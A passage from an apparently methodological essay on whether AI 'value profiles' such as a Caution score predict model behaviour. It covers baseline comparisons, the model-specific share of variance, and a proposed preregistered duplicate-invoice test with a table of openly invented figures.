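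The last row matters most because its prediction uses no data from the model in question. Blandfort and Pawar say that earlier studies of values and behaviour, including the one by Hua and colleagues, lacked such a comparison. Without it, a value profile might seem to predict a particular model's choices when it only predicts what any AI assistant would do.

They also estimate how much there is left for a profile to explain. Let r be the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. The share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model is then

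1 − (r / c)²

If r were .6 and c were .9, the share would be 1 − .44 = .56. In their data, it ranged from about .04 for predicting which academic subjects a model does poorly in to about .97 for one test of whether models acting as agents follow a company's policies. A value profile could therefore improve predictions a lot for the policy test but hardly at all for the academic subjects.

To test whether Anthropic's Caution score predicts care with money, researchers could score forty models on Caution from ordinary conversations, then have each model pay batches of invoices for several kinds of business. Each batch would contain a duplicate, and the outcome would be whether the model paid the same bill twice without asking. The payment record would show this, so no grader would need to decide whether the model had been "responsible".

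Before looking at any results, researchers would write down their prediction, the analysis they planned to run, and how small an effect would count as failure. Blandfort and Pawar's data show why. In the part they used for development, models seemed to have some special insight into themselves on two of the nine tests, but that pattern disappeared in the part they had set aside.

The next step is to compare the profile with simpler predictors, including the model's name. The name already accounts for everything constant about a model, so a profile with one Caution score per model can't add anything to it. The profile is useful only for a model when nobody has yet measured how it handles invoices. The researchers should therefore leave out whole models, fit their predictions to the rest, and test them on the models left out. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

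| Information used to predict whether a new model pays the duplicate | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The commonest outcome overall | 60% |
| Caution score alone | 70% |
| Kind of business | 68% |
| Kind of business, company and model size | 75% |
| All of those, plus refusal rate and average reply length | 77% |
| All of those, plus Caution score | 78% |

The Caution score would look valuable if an announcement included only the first two rows. The last two rows suggest that it mostly repeats information from facts that are easier to collect. If the final figure were 88 per cent, the score would add information beyond company, size, refusals and length.

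A study of forty models could reliably detect only fairly large effects. For example, if it found a correlation of .3 between Caution and care with invoices, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to .56.

The researchers should also try the Depth score in place of Caution. The two axes separate the three Claude models in nearly the same way, so if Depth predicted duplicate payments just as well, Caution's success would not support its name. They could also add a second outcome closer to the conversations the labels came from, such as whether a model asked about two medicines mentions a dangerous interaction between them. A reader can check this in a pharmacist's handbook without using any value words. If Caution predicted the drug warnings but not duplicate payments, it would describe how a model gives advice, and a company choosing a model to pay its bills would need another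 measure.
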